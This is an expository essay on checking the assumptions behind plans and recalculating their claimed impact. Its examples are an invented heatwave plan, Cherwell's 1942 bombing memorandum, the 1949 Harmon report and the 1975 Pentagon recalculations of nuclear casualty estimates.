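### Marking up a heatwave plan

Here is an invented paragraph from a city's plan for hot weather. The bold phrases are claims about size that have no figure.

> A **severe** heatwave will hit the city within ten years. The city will open 40 cooling centres in schools and libraries, with room for 12,000 people, enough for **most residents at serious risk**. Volunteers will telephone older people who live alone. Hospitals must prepare for a **modest rise** in admissions. The centres will prevent **the great majority** of heat deaths.

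Every sentence contains "will" or "must", so the word search returns the whole paragraph. Supposing that each claim is false is a better way to sort them, and looking for missing reasons reveals three assumptions the planners never wrote down.

| Assumption | Stated? | If it is false | Could events overturn it within ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centres have room for most residents at serious risk | Yes | The city needs more centres, or another plan | Yes, as the population ages |
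| Volunteers will telephone older people who live alone | Yes | The city sends letters or knocks on doors | Yes, but the plan hardly changes |
| Admissions to hospital will rise only modestly | Yes | Some patients die for lack of care | Yes, in a longer or hotter heatwave |
| People at risk will leave home and travel in the heat | No | Places stand empty, and the city has to cool people's homes | Yes, if buses stop running |
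| The electricity stays on | No | The centres become as hot as the homes | Yes, if air conditioning overloads the grid |
| Heat kills people mainly while the centres are open | No | The centres have to stay open all night | Not really, but it may be false already |

The plan opens with the claim that a severe heatwave is coming. This claim passes RAND's test of importance, because the city wouldn't provide the centres if it were false. But it is a claim about likelihood, like the yearly chance of the flood, so a reviewer checking the total can set it aside and ask what "severe" means.

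Twelve thousand places are enough for "most residents at serious risk" only if fewer than 24,000 residents are at serious risk. The planners have assumed this, perhaps without noticing, and the city's health department may well be able to say whether it is true.

The planners also go from "most" to "the great majority" in this paragraph without any calculation. Suppose 18,000 residents are at equally serious risk. The centres then have room for two-thirds of them. Even if at-risk residents fill every place and all of them survive, the other third are still at home, so the centres prevent at most two-thirds of the deaths. To claim more, the planners would have to show that the people in the centres were in more danger than those left out.

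The last row of the table shows a gap in RAND's second step. A future event is unlikely to change the hours at which heat kills people, but the planners may have those hours wrong. A reviewer who asks only what could go wrong within ten years won't discover such a mistake, so reviewers also need to check each assumption against what people already know.

### Three other ways to search

Intelligence analysts use a technique called a key assumptions check to find and test the assumptions behind a judgment. According to IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which summarises the technique from a 2015 textbook by Beebe and Pherson, a group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions on a whiteboard and criticises them. The group then sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and refines the list. Analysts can do this at the start of a project or when they review a draft.

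A key assumptions check suits forecasts and scenarios better than Assumption-Based Planning does, because a forecaster may not have a plan to revise. It is also quick. Its weakness for an audit is that an assumption can be rated "supported" without any estimate of the size of the effect. The heatwave planners might have good evidence that cooling centres save lives but no idea how many. A reviewer can fix this by writing a figure beside each supported assumption, or "none" where there isn't one.

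*Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions*, a 1981 book by Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff, sets out strategic assumption surfacing and testing, a method for organisations whose members disagree about what to do. The organiser groups people who think alike, so that the groups differ as much as possible. Each group takes a strategy, lists everyone who can affect it or be affected by it, and asks what would have to be true of those people for the strategy to succeed. It then plots these assumptions on a chart by importance and certainty. Assumptions that are important but uncertain get the most attention. The groups debate their charts and try to agree on a common set of assumptions, or at least on what they would need to find out.

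In the river town, one group might defend the sandbags and another the pumps. The sandbag group would probably mark the height of the river as fairly certain, and the pump group would disagree. The main reason to choose this method is that people find the weak points in a rival plan much faster than in their own. It takes far more time than a key assumptions check, and it needs a real disagreement. If the groups agree on a wrong assumption, they would place it among the certain ones on the chart and nobody would check it.

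The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, which is the shortest of the three. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then reads them out in turn, and the team uses the list to strengthen the plan. The case for it is largely social, because someone who says "this won't work" at a planning meeting looks disloyal, but in a premortem the leader has asked for criticism and people look clever for offering a good reason. RAND's fifth step is similar, in that planners write a hedging action by treating a failure that is only plausible as if it had happened.

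An ordinary premortem may not help much with totals. If the leader asks the council's staff to imagine that the flood plan failed and explain why, they will probably say that the crews started late or the sand ran out. Those are failures to carry out the plan, but this plan fails even if the crews do everything right. The leader should instead ask why most of the homes flooded even though the crews filled every bag on time and the river stayed below the top of the wall.

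### Keeping an assumptions log

A list of assumptions is of little use if nobody keeps it after the meeting. The British government's guidance on this followed an expensive mistake. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled the competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line after finding errors in how officials had calculated the financial guarantees they wanted from bidders. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the senior official at the Treasury, then reviewed how departments checked their models, and a working group that followed his review compiled the original guidance.

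The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), describes an assumptions log with an entry for each assumption behind a piece of analysis, including any that came from the person who commissioned the work. An entry should describe the assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record when and why it was made, who made it, and who signed it off.

Quantifying the effect matters most for an audit of overall impact. The river town's entry might read: "The water stays below the top of the wall. If it rises ten centimetres above the top, the number of homes kept dry falls from 1,200 to almost none." An official can see from this where the plan is weak without understanding hydraulics. If an analyst can't fill in the effect, the blank shows other readers that the assumption is unquantified.

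The log's fields are a recommendation, which the guidance marks with "should". Officials must either include them or explain why they haven't. The guidance uses "shall" for requirements, such as the rule that someone other than the analyst must check the work. A reviewer who finds a log without figures is therefore entitled to an explanation, but not necessarily to the figures.

A signed-off assumption may still be false. The log records who accepted it, which helps when something goes wrong, but a busy official may sign forty entries in an afternoon without checking each one.

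### Evidence that the techniques work

There is little evidence that RAND's planning method works. RAND conceded in its 1993 report that "nothing done in the short term can 'prove' the efficacy of a planning methodology". Following a single plan for years wouldn't prove it either, unless the organisation also ran a competing plan for comparison. RAND's team proposed to judge the method by whether planners found it useful, and called it a success because Army planners had adopted it. But planners can like a method that fails to reveal their worst assumption, because they don't know it was missed.

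Dewar's evidence in the 2002 book comes from his own experience. By then, all four main American military services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company had used the method. He says that a typical application finds one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. The suggestion was good, but many outsiders might have made it in 2000 without any method. Dewar doesn't count the assumptions his team missed.

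There is better evidence that unexamined assumptions do damage. Arena and Mayer report that failed framing assumptions contributed to breaches of the Nunn-McCurdy limits, which Congress set on cost growth in major weapons programmes. F-35 managers assumed that the competing prototypes closely resembled the production aircraft, and that the versions would have enough in common to save money. Managers of a satellite launch programme assumed that the commercial launch market would be healthy. But investigators identified these assumptions after the programmes had got into trouble. People at a workshop held at the start might have missed them, or listed them along with thirty others that caused no problems.

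The premortem, with its few minutes of silent writing, and the RAND workshop both have participants write down their ideas before discussing them. Research on groups gives this practice some support. Arena and Mayer cite work on brainstorming, including a 2007 meta-analysis by DeRosa, Smith and Hantula, for the view that people do better when they share written ideas in a structured way than when they simply talk. This research doesn't show that the extra ideas include the assumption that would make the plan fail if it were false.

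Official guidance doesn't guarantee good checking either. The Government Analysis Function reports that, years after the guidance was first published, the Department for Education made an error in its 2024–25 school funding allocations that its quality assurance missed.

The same guidance mentions that the energy department trains its analysts on a deliberately sabotaged model. A similar exercise with plans could supply some of the missing evidence. An organisation could remove from a plan's text a few assumptions the plan depends on, then give copies to several teams. One team would simply read the plan carefully, and each of the others would use a different technique. Counting what each team found would take about a day, and the results would include the assumptions that teams missed, which Dewar's anecdotes leave out.

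## Rebuilding the calculation: the bombing plans of 1942 and 1949

After listing a plan's assumptions, the reviewer puts them back into a calculation to see whether they produce the total that the planners claimed. Many claims about impact come from multiplying the number of actions by the share that work and by the effect of each one that does. The reviewer writes out this multiplication, checks every number, and then asks whether the result would be enough to achieve the plan's aim.

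On 30 March 1942 Lord Cherwell (formerly Frederick Lindemann), Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a one-page memorandum with a calculation of this kind. The British government was arguing over whether to expand its bomber force or give more to the army and navy. Cherwell proposed that the Royal Air Force (RAF) destroy the housing in Germany's large towns. He had "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people".

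### Writing the claim as a product

Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum* reprints the text, and the calculation has four inputs:

- Britain would build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943.
- Each would drop about 40 tons of bombs in its lifetime, from nearly 14 sorties carrying three tons each.
- Half of the bombs would land on built-up areas.
- Each ton that did so would make 100 to 200 people homeless.

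Multiplied together, these give the number of people made homeless:

bombers × tons per bomber × share on built-up areas × people per ton

= 10,000 × 40 × 0.5 × (100 to 200)

= 20 million to 40 million people

Writing the units beside each number is a quick check for missing factors. Bombers times tons per bomber gives tons, and tons times people per ton gives people, so nothing is missing. If the units had come out as "people per month", the reviewer would know that the result still had to be multiplied by a number of months.

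Cherwell wrote that the "great majority" of the 22 million people in Germany's 58 largest towns would lose their homes, but he didn't write down the range of 20 to 40 million homeless that this claim depends on. The bottom of the range is 91% of the towns' population, and the top is almost twice that population.

The top of the range is impossible because a ton of bombs can't make people homeless if an earlier ton has already done so. If the bombs fall at random across the towns, the share of people made homeless is 1 − e^(−*h*/*p*), where *h* is the figure from the product and *p* is the population. This gives 60% of the 22 million when *h* is 20 million, and 84% when it is 40 million. So on Cherwell's own inputs, "the great majority" is right at the top of his range but somewhat exaggerated at the bottom.

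### Checking the inputs

Cherwell took the figure of 100 to 200 people made homeless per ton from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns. Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history of British social policy during the war, later made a similar calculation for London and other large cities. In his chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*, he calculated that one ton of high explosive on a built-up area made 115 people homeless, within Cherwell's range. But 80 of them could eventually return, and only 35 lost their homes for good. A ton destroyed about ten houses, compared with Cherwell's estimate of 20 to 40.

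The difference matters because Cherwell's argument about morale concerned people whose houses had been demolished. If only they count, his 200,000 tons on built-up areas would produce 7 million homeless, even before allowing for bombs that hit the same place twice. He used a broad definition of homelessness to calculate the number and a narrow one to explain why homelessness would damage morale. A reviewer can catch this by writing a definition as well as a unit beside each input.

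Titmuss's rates are uncertain too. He assumed that the Germans dropped about 71,000 tons on Britain during the war, while German claims implied about 174,000. He pointed out that if his tonnage was too low, he would have to lower his estimate of the damage per ton.

Much better evidence existed on accuracy, and Cherwell had asked for it himself. He had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, compare 633 photographs taken from bombers with what the crews said they had hit. The Butt Report, dated 18 August 1941, covered night raids in June and July. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was one in four over Germany and one in ten over the industrial Ruhr. Under a new moon, it fell to one in fifteen.

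These figures leave out the aircraft that never attacked, so the proportion of all sorties that came within five miles of the target was lower. Those aircraft also affect a second input, because Cherwell multiplied bomb loads by sorties as if every aircraft that took off would drop its bombs on Germany. Five miles is also a generous margin, since a circle with that radius covers nearly 80 square miles and a bomb inside it could have landed in a field.

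Cherwell could still have defended his figure of one half, because he was proposing to aim at whole towns, where a bomb that missed the railway station might hit a street of houses. A post-war analysis found that 49% of the bombs RAF Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country. The other 51% presumably hit something built, though not necessarily one of the 58 towns. He was also counting on new radio navigation equipment, with which he thought the towns "should be easy to find and hit". In March 1942, one half was a forecast of how well untried equipment would work, but the memorandum presented it alongside measured numbers as though it had been measured too.

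The memorandum also gives no date by which the people would be homeless. Bombers built in June 1943 would still have nearly all their sorties ahead of them, so the total would not reach 400,000 tons until well after the middle of that year. Meanwhile, people would repair houses, move in with relatives or leave for the countryside, so the number homeless on any one day would be smaller than the number who had ever been bombed out.

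### Recalculating with Tizard's figures

Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, wrote to Cherwell on 15 April to question the inputs. Tizard wanted a much smaller bombing offensive, which he thought would tie up German defences just as well. He expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000. He doubted that the navigation equipment would be ready before 1943, and thought no more than 25% of the bombs would land on target, the same proportion as the Butt Report's one in four over Germany.

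With those two changes, 7,000 bombers drop 280,000 tons, of which 70,000 land on built-up areas. Tizard's own figure was no more than 50,000 tons, so he must have reduced something else as well. If it was the load, each bomber would drop under 30 tons in its lifetime.

| Inputs | Tons on built-up areas | People made homeless | Share of the 22 million, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherwell's | 200,000 | 20–40 million | 60–84% |
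| Cherwell's, with Tizard's bomber numbers and accuracy | 70,000 | 7–14 million | 27–47% |
| Tizard's tonnage, with Cherwell's rate per ton | 50,000 | 5–10 million | 20–37% |

Even the best case under Tizard's inputs leaves more than half of the townspeople in their homes. Together, the two corrections cut the tonnage on target by nearly two thirds.

Patrick Blackett, a physicist who ran operational research for the Royal Navy, thought Cherwell's estimate was about six times too high, which would reduce Cherwell's range to 3.3 to 6.7 million people. Blackett and Tizard both had reasons to want fewer bombers, since the navy needed long-range aircraft against submarines, but the reviewer can test their inputs the same way as Cherwell's.

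A reviewer who looks only for exaggeration would miss the omissions that lowered the estimate. Cherwell noted that he had left out 6,000 heavy bombers promised by the United States, as well as fire and the breakdown of public services. If all the American aircraft had arrived and flown as often as the British ones, then even with Tizard's 7,000 and his 25%, the combined force would have dropped 130,000 tons of bombs on built-up areas. That would have made 13 to 26 million people homeless before allowing for overlap, or 45–69% of the townspeople after.

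At the Air Ministry, Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, compared Cherwell's estimate of the tonnage needed for decisive damage with one by Arthur Tedder, an RAF commander. He found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. Whether the plan could meet that figure depends on whether it means tons dropped or tons landing on towns. With Tizard's inputs, the bombers would drop 280,000 tons, which is enough, but only 70,000 would land on towns, which is far too little. The two estimates, both by advocates of bombing, may also agree because both men started from the same raids on British towns.

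Cherwell replied to Tizard that the exact figures didn't matter. He said he had made the calculation for the prime minister's benefit and hadn't meant it as statistical analysis. He added that an intensive campaign would be catastrophic for Germany even on Tizard's low figures (Cherwell, 1942, *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*).

He may have been right, since 5 million homeless people would be a catastrophe for any country. But his claim had changed since March, when he argued that Germany would break because most of the people in its large towns would be homeless. In April he accepted for the sake of argument that most of them might not be, and kept the conclusion. He also didn't say how many homeless people would be "catastrophic", so no correction to the inputs could count against the claim.

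Tizard's objections didn't change the policy. The RAF had received its order to bomb built-up areas on 14 February, six weeks before the memorandum, so Cherwell's figure came after the campaign had begun. The cabinet asked a judge, John Singleton, to look into the dispute. On 20 May he reported that if Russia held out on land, he doubted Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing. That judgment didn't settle how many bombs would hit a town.

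### The forecast of British air-raid deaths

A few years earlier, British officials had overestimated the casualties that bombing would cause in their own cities. They planned hospitals assuming that each ton of bombs would cause 50 to 72 casualties, a third of them fatal. This rate came mainly from a few raids on London in 1917 and 1918. By one estimate, a 60-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. In the whole war, about 60,000 civilians died in Britain and 235,000 were injured.

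Rebuilding the estimate of 600,000 deaths shows that the number of bombs can't be the main reason it was wrong. At 50 to 72 casualties per ton, 1.8 million casualties would take 25,000 to 36,000 tons of bombs. Britain received about twice that over the war and had a tenth of the predicted deaths. The Germans did drop fewer bombs than expected on London, where officials thought 3,500 tons might fall in the first 24 hours and about 10,000 in the first fortnight. London didn't receive 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the entire war.

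Most of the error was therefore in the casualty rate per ton. *Arithmetic of Stress* shows that a ton of bombs dropped on a large city at night caused 15 to 20 casualties, including four or five deaths. Bombs that fell outside the cities caused fewer. Titmuss attributes part of the gap to shelters and other protection, and part to officials' uncritical use of the old evidence and the lack of research on high explosive.

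The same officials underestimated homelessness. Per ton, the bombs damaged more houses than they had expected, and 35 people were bombed out of their homes for every civilian killed. By June 1941, about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point. The authorities had prepared for the dead and injured but had given little thought to survivors with nowhere to live. A forecast can be much too high for one consequence and too low for another, so a reviewer shouldn't correct all of it by a single factor.

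### From homes to morale

Cherwell aimed to break the Germans' will to fight. Even with a correct figure for homelessness, he would still have needed to know how many people had to lose their homes before it broke.

His evidence was Hull, where German bombs had demolished a tenth of the houses and "signs of strain were evident". He wrote that the RAF could do ten times as much harm to each of the 58 towns, and concluded that this would be enough. Ten times a tenth is all the houses, but that calculation doesn't show how people would respond to losing them. Strain might grow in proportion to the damage or level off as people adapted, and neither pattern has an obvious point at which a population gives up.

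The scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman published their survey of Birmingham and Hull on 8 April, nine days after Cherwell's memorandum. They found anxiety, but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town. The physiologist A. V. Hill had already told Parliament that February that Britain lost about as much production in the worst month of the Blitz as over the Easter holidays. Cherwell thus based his prediction of a collapse on a town that was still working after losing a tenth of its houses.

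After the war, the United States War Department's *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey* (1945) found that Allied bombing had destroyed or heavily damaged 3.6 million German homes, about 20% of the total, killed some 300,000 civilians, and made 7.5 million people homeless. The survey concluded that Germans had lost faith in victory and in their leaders, but kept working efficiently for as long as they had the physical means.

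That seriously weakens Cherwell's last step but doesn't completely refute it. The 7.5 million people made homeless equal about a third of the population of his 58 towns, and he had predicted a collapse when most of that population was homeless, so his prediction was never tested. The result counts more heavily against his letter to Tizard, in which he was content with the lower figures. Germany lost roughly as many homes as Tizard's inputs would have predicted, though over a longer period, and fought until Allied armies had occupied it.

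The tonnage makes the original calculation look worse. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey put the bombs dropped inside Germany at about 1.36 million tons. They made 7.5 million people homeless, or between five and six per ton. Cherwell had expected 50 to 100 per ton dropped, after allowing for misses. The comparison is unfair to him because crews aimed many of the bombs at railways, oil plants and other targets away from housing, and many others fell on ruins. But by his calculation, less than a third of that tonnage, 400,000 tons, would have made at least 20 million people homeless.

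The air force had also been changing its goal. In September 1941 its planners calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns, and Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, argued that such a force could win the war in six months. When Churchill expressed doubts, the Air Staff replied that bombing would at least weaken Germany enough for British troops to return to the Continent. These goals require different, perhaps very different, amounts of damage, but the size of the proposed force stayed the same. A reviewer should have the planners write down their goal, and how much damage would achieve it, before showing them the recalculated total.

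### The Harmon report: would destroying 70 cities win the war?

In October 1948 the US secretary of defense, James Forrestal, asked for a study of this last step. The American war plan, Trojan, opened with attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas, mostly with atomic bombs, over about 30 days. Forrestal wanted to know how the attacks would affect the Soviet war effort, including the Soviet people's will to fight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the work to a committee under General Hubert Harmon, with two officers each from the Air Force, Army and Navy.

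On 12 May, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) reported in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause 4 million other casualties, in cities with a combined population of 28 million. It would not, on its own, "bring about capitulation, destroy the roots of Communism" or critically weaken the leaders' control.

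These deaths are a small fraction of those the Chiefs would later expect from the 1961 war plan, because the United States had far fewer and smaller bombs in 1949.

About ten percentage points of the committee's estimate of industrial damage, a quarter or more of the final figure, seem to rest on judgment. Its officers first calculated how much of the Soviet Union's urban area the bombs would damage, and assumed that industry is mostly found where people live. This gave severe damage to 20 to 30% of industry. They then raised the figure to 30 to 40% to account for cumulative effects, such as exhausted workers and the loss of suppliers. These effects are real, but the main discussion describes them only in words. The officers acknowledged that the precision of some of their percentages was "unrealistic in the light of the many unknowns", and said they had kept them because they were the results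 of exact calculations.

An average of 30 to 40% also covers very different industries:

| Industry | Capacity with at least a 70% chance of severe damage |
|---|---|
| High-octane aviation fuel | 100% |
| Oil refining | 76% |
| Aircraft engines | 68% |
| Aircraft assembly | 59% |
| Synthetic rubber | 57% |
| Raw steel | 45.5% |
| Machine tools | 24% |
| Electricity generation | 1% |

To estimate how this damage would affect the outcome of the war, the committee considered the Soviet will to fight and the Soviet ability to fight separately. The officers expected that atomic bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda about foreign powers for most people, unite them, and increase their will to fight. A minority might hope for liberation, but the officers did not expect them to affect the war effort appreciably unless far better opportunities arose. Cherwell had assumed almost the opposite about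 the Germans.

The effect on the Soviet ability to fight depended on timing. Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken later as fuel and equipment ran short. Intelligence officers expected the heaviest Soviet ground fighting in roughly the first 90 days. But the loss of steel would matter mainly over the long term, and the shortage of synthetic rubber wouldn't become critical until the second year. Much of the effect of the 30 to 40% loss would therefore come too late to stop the first offensives.

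Fuel was the exception, because nearly everything an army does requires it. The officers thought petroleum supplies would become critical quickly, but the date depended on the size of Soviet stockpiles, about which the United States had little reliable information. The whole plan therefore depended on an assumption about those stockpiles. A reviewer who looked only at the overall figure for industry would not have asked about them.

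Trojan's stated purpose was to attack the Soviet Union's capacity to make war, and the committee regarded the air offensive as one part of a larger effort, so none of this means the plan failed on its own terms. The officers still called the advantages of using atomic bombs early "transcending" and recommended every reasonable effort to deliver as many as possible. But they ruled out the idea that the bombs would make the rest of the war unnecessary.

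### How the services received it

The study appeared during a fight over budgets. In late April 1949 Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor, had cancelled the Navy's new supercarrier. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the heads of the Army and Air Force had opposed the ship because it would duplicate the work of land-based bombers. The Air Force therefore stood to gain from a high estimate of what bombing could do, and the Navy from a low one. Because the committee included both services, the text they agreed on deserves more trust than a study by either one alone.

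The Joint Chiefs accepted the conclusions "in general", with reservations that they set out in a draft covering memorandum and revised on 28 July. They called the 30 to 40% figure a valid measure of overall damage, and noted that damage to oil would be greater and that such sudden destruction should slow recovery. But they wrote that psychological reactions could not be firmly evaluated, and that readers should treat the conclusions about them as informed opinion.

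The caution was fair, since the committee had used almost the same words about its own work, but the Chiefs applied it unevenly. The industrial figure also contained a good deal of judgment, and they let it stand because it was a number. They told the secretary to discount the finding on capitulation, which had the most to do with whether bombing alone could win. They didn't offer a better estimate or explain what evidence would produce one.

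### The missing input: how many bombs would arrive

Harmon's officers had assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target. Their instructions excluded the chances of delivery from the study, and the Chiefs repeated this exclusion in the covering memorandum. The officers also assumed a circular error of 3,000 feet, so half the bombs would land within that distance of the aiming point.

There were good reasons to doubt both. Trojan's planners meant to attack 70 areas in 30 days, but in early 1948 the United States could hardly have assembled 20 atomic bombs in that time. A newer type of bomb later cut the assembly time from two days to less than one. In 1948 the Air Force's chief of staff also sent the aviator Charles Lindbergh to fly with the crews of the Strategic Air Command. After ten weeks he reported that the average pilot was less skilled than an airline pilot. Crews had been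 practising from 15,000 feet, far below the height at which they would fight, and had practised radar bombing on reflectors that were easy to find. If the 3,000-foot figure came from scores in this kind of practice, it was too small.

The committee did give readers a way to correct for the missing input, in a table of results for smaller numbers of bombs:

| Share of bombs delivered | Deaths | Other casualties | Urban area with at least superficial damage |
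|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 750,000 | 1 million | 9% |
| 50% | 1.5 million | 2 million | 18% |
| 75% | 2.25 million | 3 million | 27% |
| 100% | 3 million | 4 million | 35% |

The last row has 3 million deaths where the conclusions have 2.7 million, probably because of rounding. Every figure in the table falls in proportion to the number of bombs. The officers warned that this shortcut would not work for an individual industry, such as oil refining, where a few large plants matter more than the area hit. If the bombs meant for the refineries fail to arrive, half the bombs could do much less than half the damage to fuel supplies.

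In September 1949 the Chiefs asked the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a new Pentagon office of officers and civilian scientists, to study whether the bombers would reach their aiming points, how accurately they would bomb, how much damage and loss of life would follow, and how this would affect Soviet military power. The National Archives' *The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group* (2018) reprints the request. The Chiefs told the group to start with the first two questions, which concerned delivery, because Harmon's committee had dealt with parts of the others.

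The group finished its Report No. 1 by January 1950. The report was not among the group's papers that the National Archives was opening in 2018. The study made a serious attempt to estimate the two inputs to the calculation that Harmon's committee had taken as given. The Chiefs had said they would revise Harmon's conclusions once they knew what percentage of bombs was likely to arrive.

A later study by the same group shows why that percentage is hard to estimate. In 1952 its analysts calculated how well American air defences would cope with Soviet bombers in 1954. Cities with guided missiles would have an 80% chance of shooting down a single bomber at high or medium altitude before it dropped its bomb. If several bombers attacked together, the defences would be two to ten times less effective, cutting that chance to between 8% and 40%. The share of bombs delivered therefore depends on how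 many bombers attack together, so an analyst can't calculate it for one aircraft and apply it to a larger raid.

By 1950 three bodies had each worked on part of the American calculation. The intelligence officers who estimated how far Soviet armies would advance had not been told when, on what scale or how effectively the Allies might use atomic weapons, so they left the bombing out of their estimate. Harmon's committee estimated the damage from the bombing but was not allowed to consider delivery. The evaluation group studied delivery and accuracy, and the Chiefs told it not to assess the effect on Soviet military power until they asked.

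## Changing the assumptions to see how far the total moves

Harmon's table of deaths for different shares of the planned bombs is a sensitivity test, a recalculation with different inputs to see how far the result moves. His committee varied only the number of bombs. In 1975 the Pentagon varied more assumptions when it recalculated its estimate of the deaths in a "limited" nuclear war, after a panel of outside experts had challenged many of them. One of the new totals was about 23 times the original, and it assumed a much heavier attack on the missile silos.

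### The figures Schlesinger gave the Senate

The original estimate supported a new policy. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, heard their first briefing on the nuclear war plan in January 1969. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) reports that the enormous attack options startled them, partly because they thought no one could use them in a crisis over Europe or Asia. In early 1974 Nixon ordered the government to plan smaller attacks. Schlesinger's annual report of 4 March, quoted in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006), called these "selective and discriminating options".

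Schlesinger argued that the Soviet Union might attack only military targets, and that the United States needed a way to respond on the same scale. His argument depended on a low death toll, because few people in Washington would call an attack on missile silos limited if it killed tens of millions of Americans.

He gave senators several figures. At the March hearing he spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of casualties, but *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) quotes him as saying at the same hearing that he meant "15,000, 20,000, 25,000". He never explained where the lower numbers came from. His September calculation showed 800,000 deaths and about as many people injured or ill. He summed up the toll as around a million for an attack on the silos and 500,000 for one on the bomber bases, compared with 95 to 100 million in an all-out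 war.

### What each assumption did to the total

The estimate of 800,000 deaths was based on the assumption that one warhead of one megaton, equivalent to a million tons of TNT, would explode in the air over each of the 1,054 silos. Most silos were far from cities, so fallout would cause most of the deaths.

Fallout depends heavily on how high the warhead explodes. A warhead that explodes at the surface melts or vaporises thousands of tons of soil and rock, which mix with its radioactive products and rise about eight miles. The larger particles come down within a day or so, over an area stretching hundreds of miles downwind. Scientific American reported the Pentagon's own finding that surface bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths as airbursts, other things being equal. The two would destroy silos about equally well, but an airburst has to be placed more precisely, so an attacker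 unsure of its missiles' accuracy would have a good reason to choose surface bursts. Schlesinger's figure was based on airbursts, which would kill fewer Americans.

The wind determines who is under the fallout. For one attack, the Pentagon's total was three times higher with typical March winds than with typical June winds. Drell and von Hippel illustrated the effect of wind speed with an attack on the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, with two one-megaton surface bursts on each. The zone in which fallout would kill at least half the people indoors reached the border between Illinois and Indiana in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, and Virginia in a 60-mile-an-hour wind. Research can't remove this uncertainty, because nobody knows the date of the attack. The Office of Technology Assessment later pointed out that forecasters can't predict the course of a snowstorm even one day ahead.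 A reviewer can only ask for the total under several winds.

Walls and earth shelter people from radiation, and analysts measure how well with a protection factor. A factor of 3, typical of the ground floor of a house, means that a third of the radiation gets through, and a factor of 50 means that 2% does. The Pentagon assumed that about 60% of people would seek and reach the best shelter in their area, and assigned everyone else a factor of 3. When its analysts halved the protection factors, estimated deaths rose by more than 50%.

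The Pentagon also assumed that people would stay under cover for 30 days. The panel doubted that city dwellers knew where their shelters were, or that the shelters held a month's supplies. Daugherty and colleagues calculated that even people who had perfect protection for two days, then went outside for only two hours a day, would have an effective protection factor of about 20. The Pentagon had assumed that roughly a third of the population would be in shelters with factors of 50 to 100.

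Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner, two physicists who favoured civil defence, thought that two weeks under cover would be enough. In an exchange with Drell, reprinted in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), they calculated that less than 7% of the radiation would come after that. But they counted from one minute after the explosion, when the fallout would still be in the air. Drell and von Hippel counted from ten hours, a typical time for fallout to reach the ground, and found that 25% of the dose was still to come after 40 days. Most of the disagreement comes from the starting time. Broyles and Wigner had a better argument, that the body can repair much of the damage when it receives the dose slowly, though the Pentagon's calculation already allowed for some repair.

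### Separating the assumptions from the attack

The Pentagon sent the Senate its new calculations in July 1975. Set beside the earlier ones, they look like a steady climb as the attack gets heavier:

| Attack on each silo | Shelter and wind | Deaths | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1-megaton airburst | Original shelter, August winds | 0.8 million | Well under half |
| One 1-megaton surface burst | Original shelter, August winds | 3.0 million | About the same |
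| Two 550-kiloton warheads, one in the air and one at the surface | Protection cut by 25%, March winds | 5.6 million | 42% |
| Two 3-megaton warheads, one in the air and one at the surface | Protection cut by 25%, March winds | 18.3 million | 80% |

The first two rows differ only in the height of the explosion, so the surface bursts account for the whole increase from 0.8 to 3.0 million. The last two rows differ only in the size of the warheads. But between the second and third rows, the analysts changed the warheads, the shelter and the winds at once.

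Drell expected that, with the same shelter, the one-megaton surface burst would kill more people than the pair of smaller warheads, since only one of the pair explodes at the surface. If he was right, the poorer shelter and the March winds caused the entire increase from 3.0 to 5.6 million deaths, and the change to smaller warheads alone would probably have lowered the total.

The total therefore rose by a factor of about 3.8 from the surface bursts, 1.9 from the middle step and 3.3 from the bigger warheads, or about 23 overall. Saying that the Pentagon was wrong by a factor of 23 combines two different criticisms. If deaths rise because people are less well sheltered, the first estimate was too low for the attack it described. If they rise because the warheads are bigger, the first estimate may have been right for the attack it described, and the question is whether anyone would launch that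 attack.

The reviewer can avoid this confusion by asking for one more calculation, which in this case would have been the original attack with the new assumptions about shelter and winds. The difference between that total and 800,000 would be the effect of the new assumptions alone.

### Asking what the attack would achieve

The panel also asked how much damage each attack would do to its military targets. This was its strongest test, because an analyst can make the death toll as low as they like by assuming a smaller attack. The Pentagon had told the Senate how many people would die without saying how many missiles would survive.

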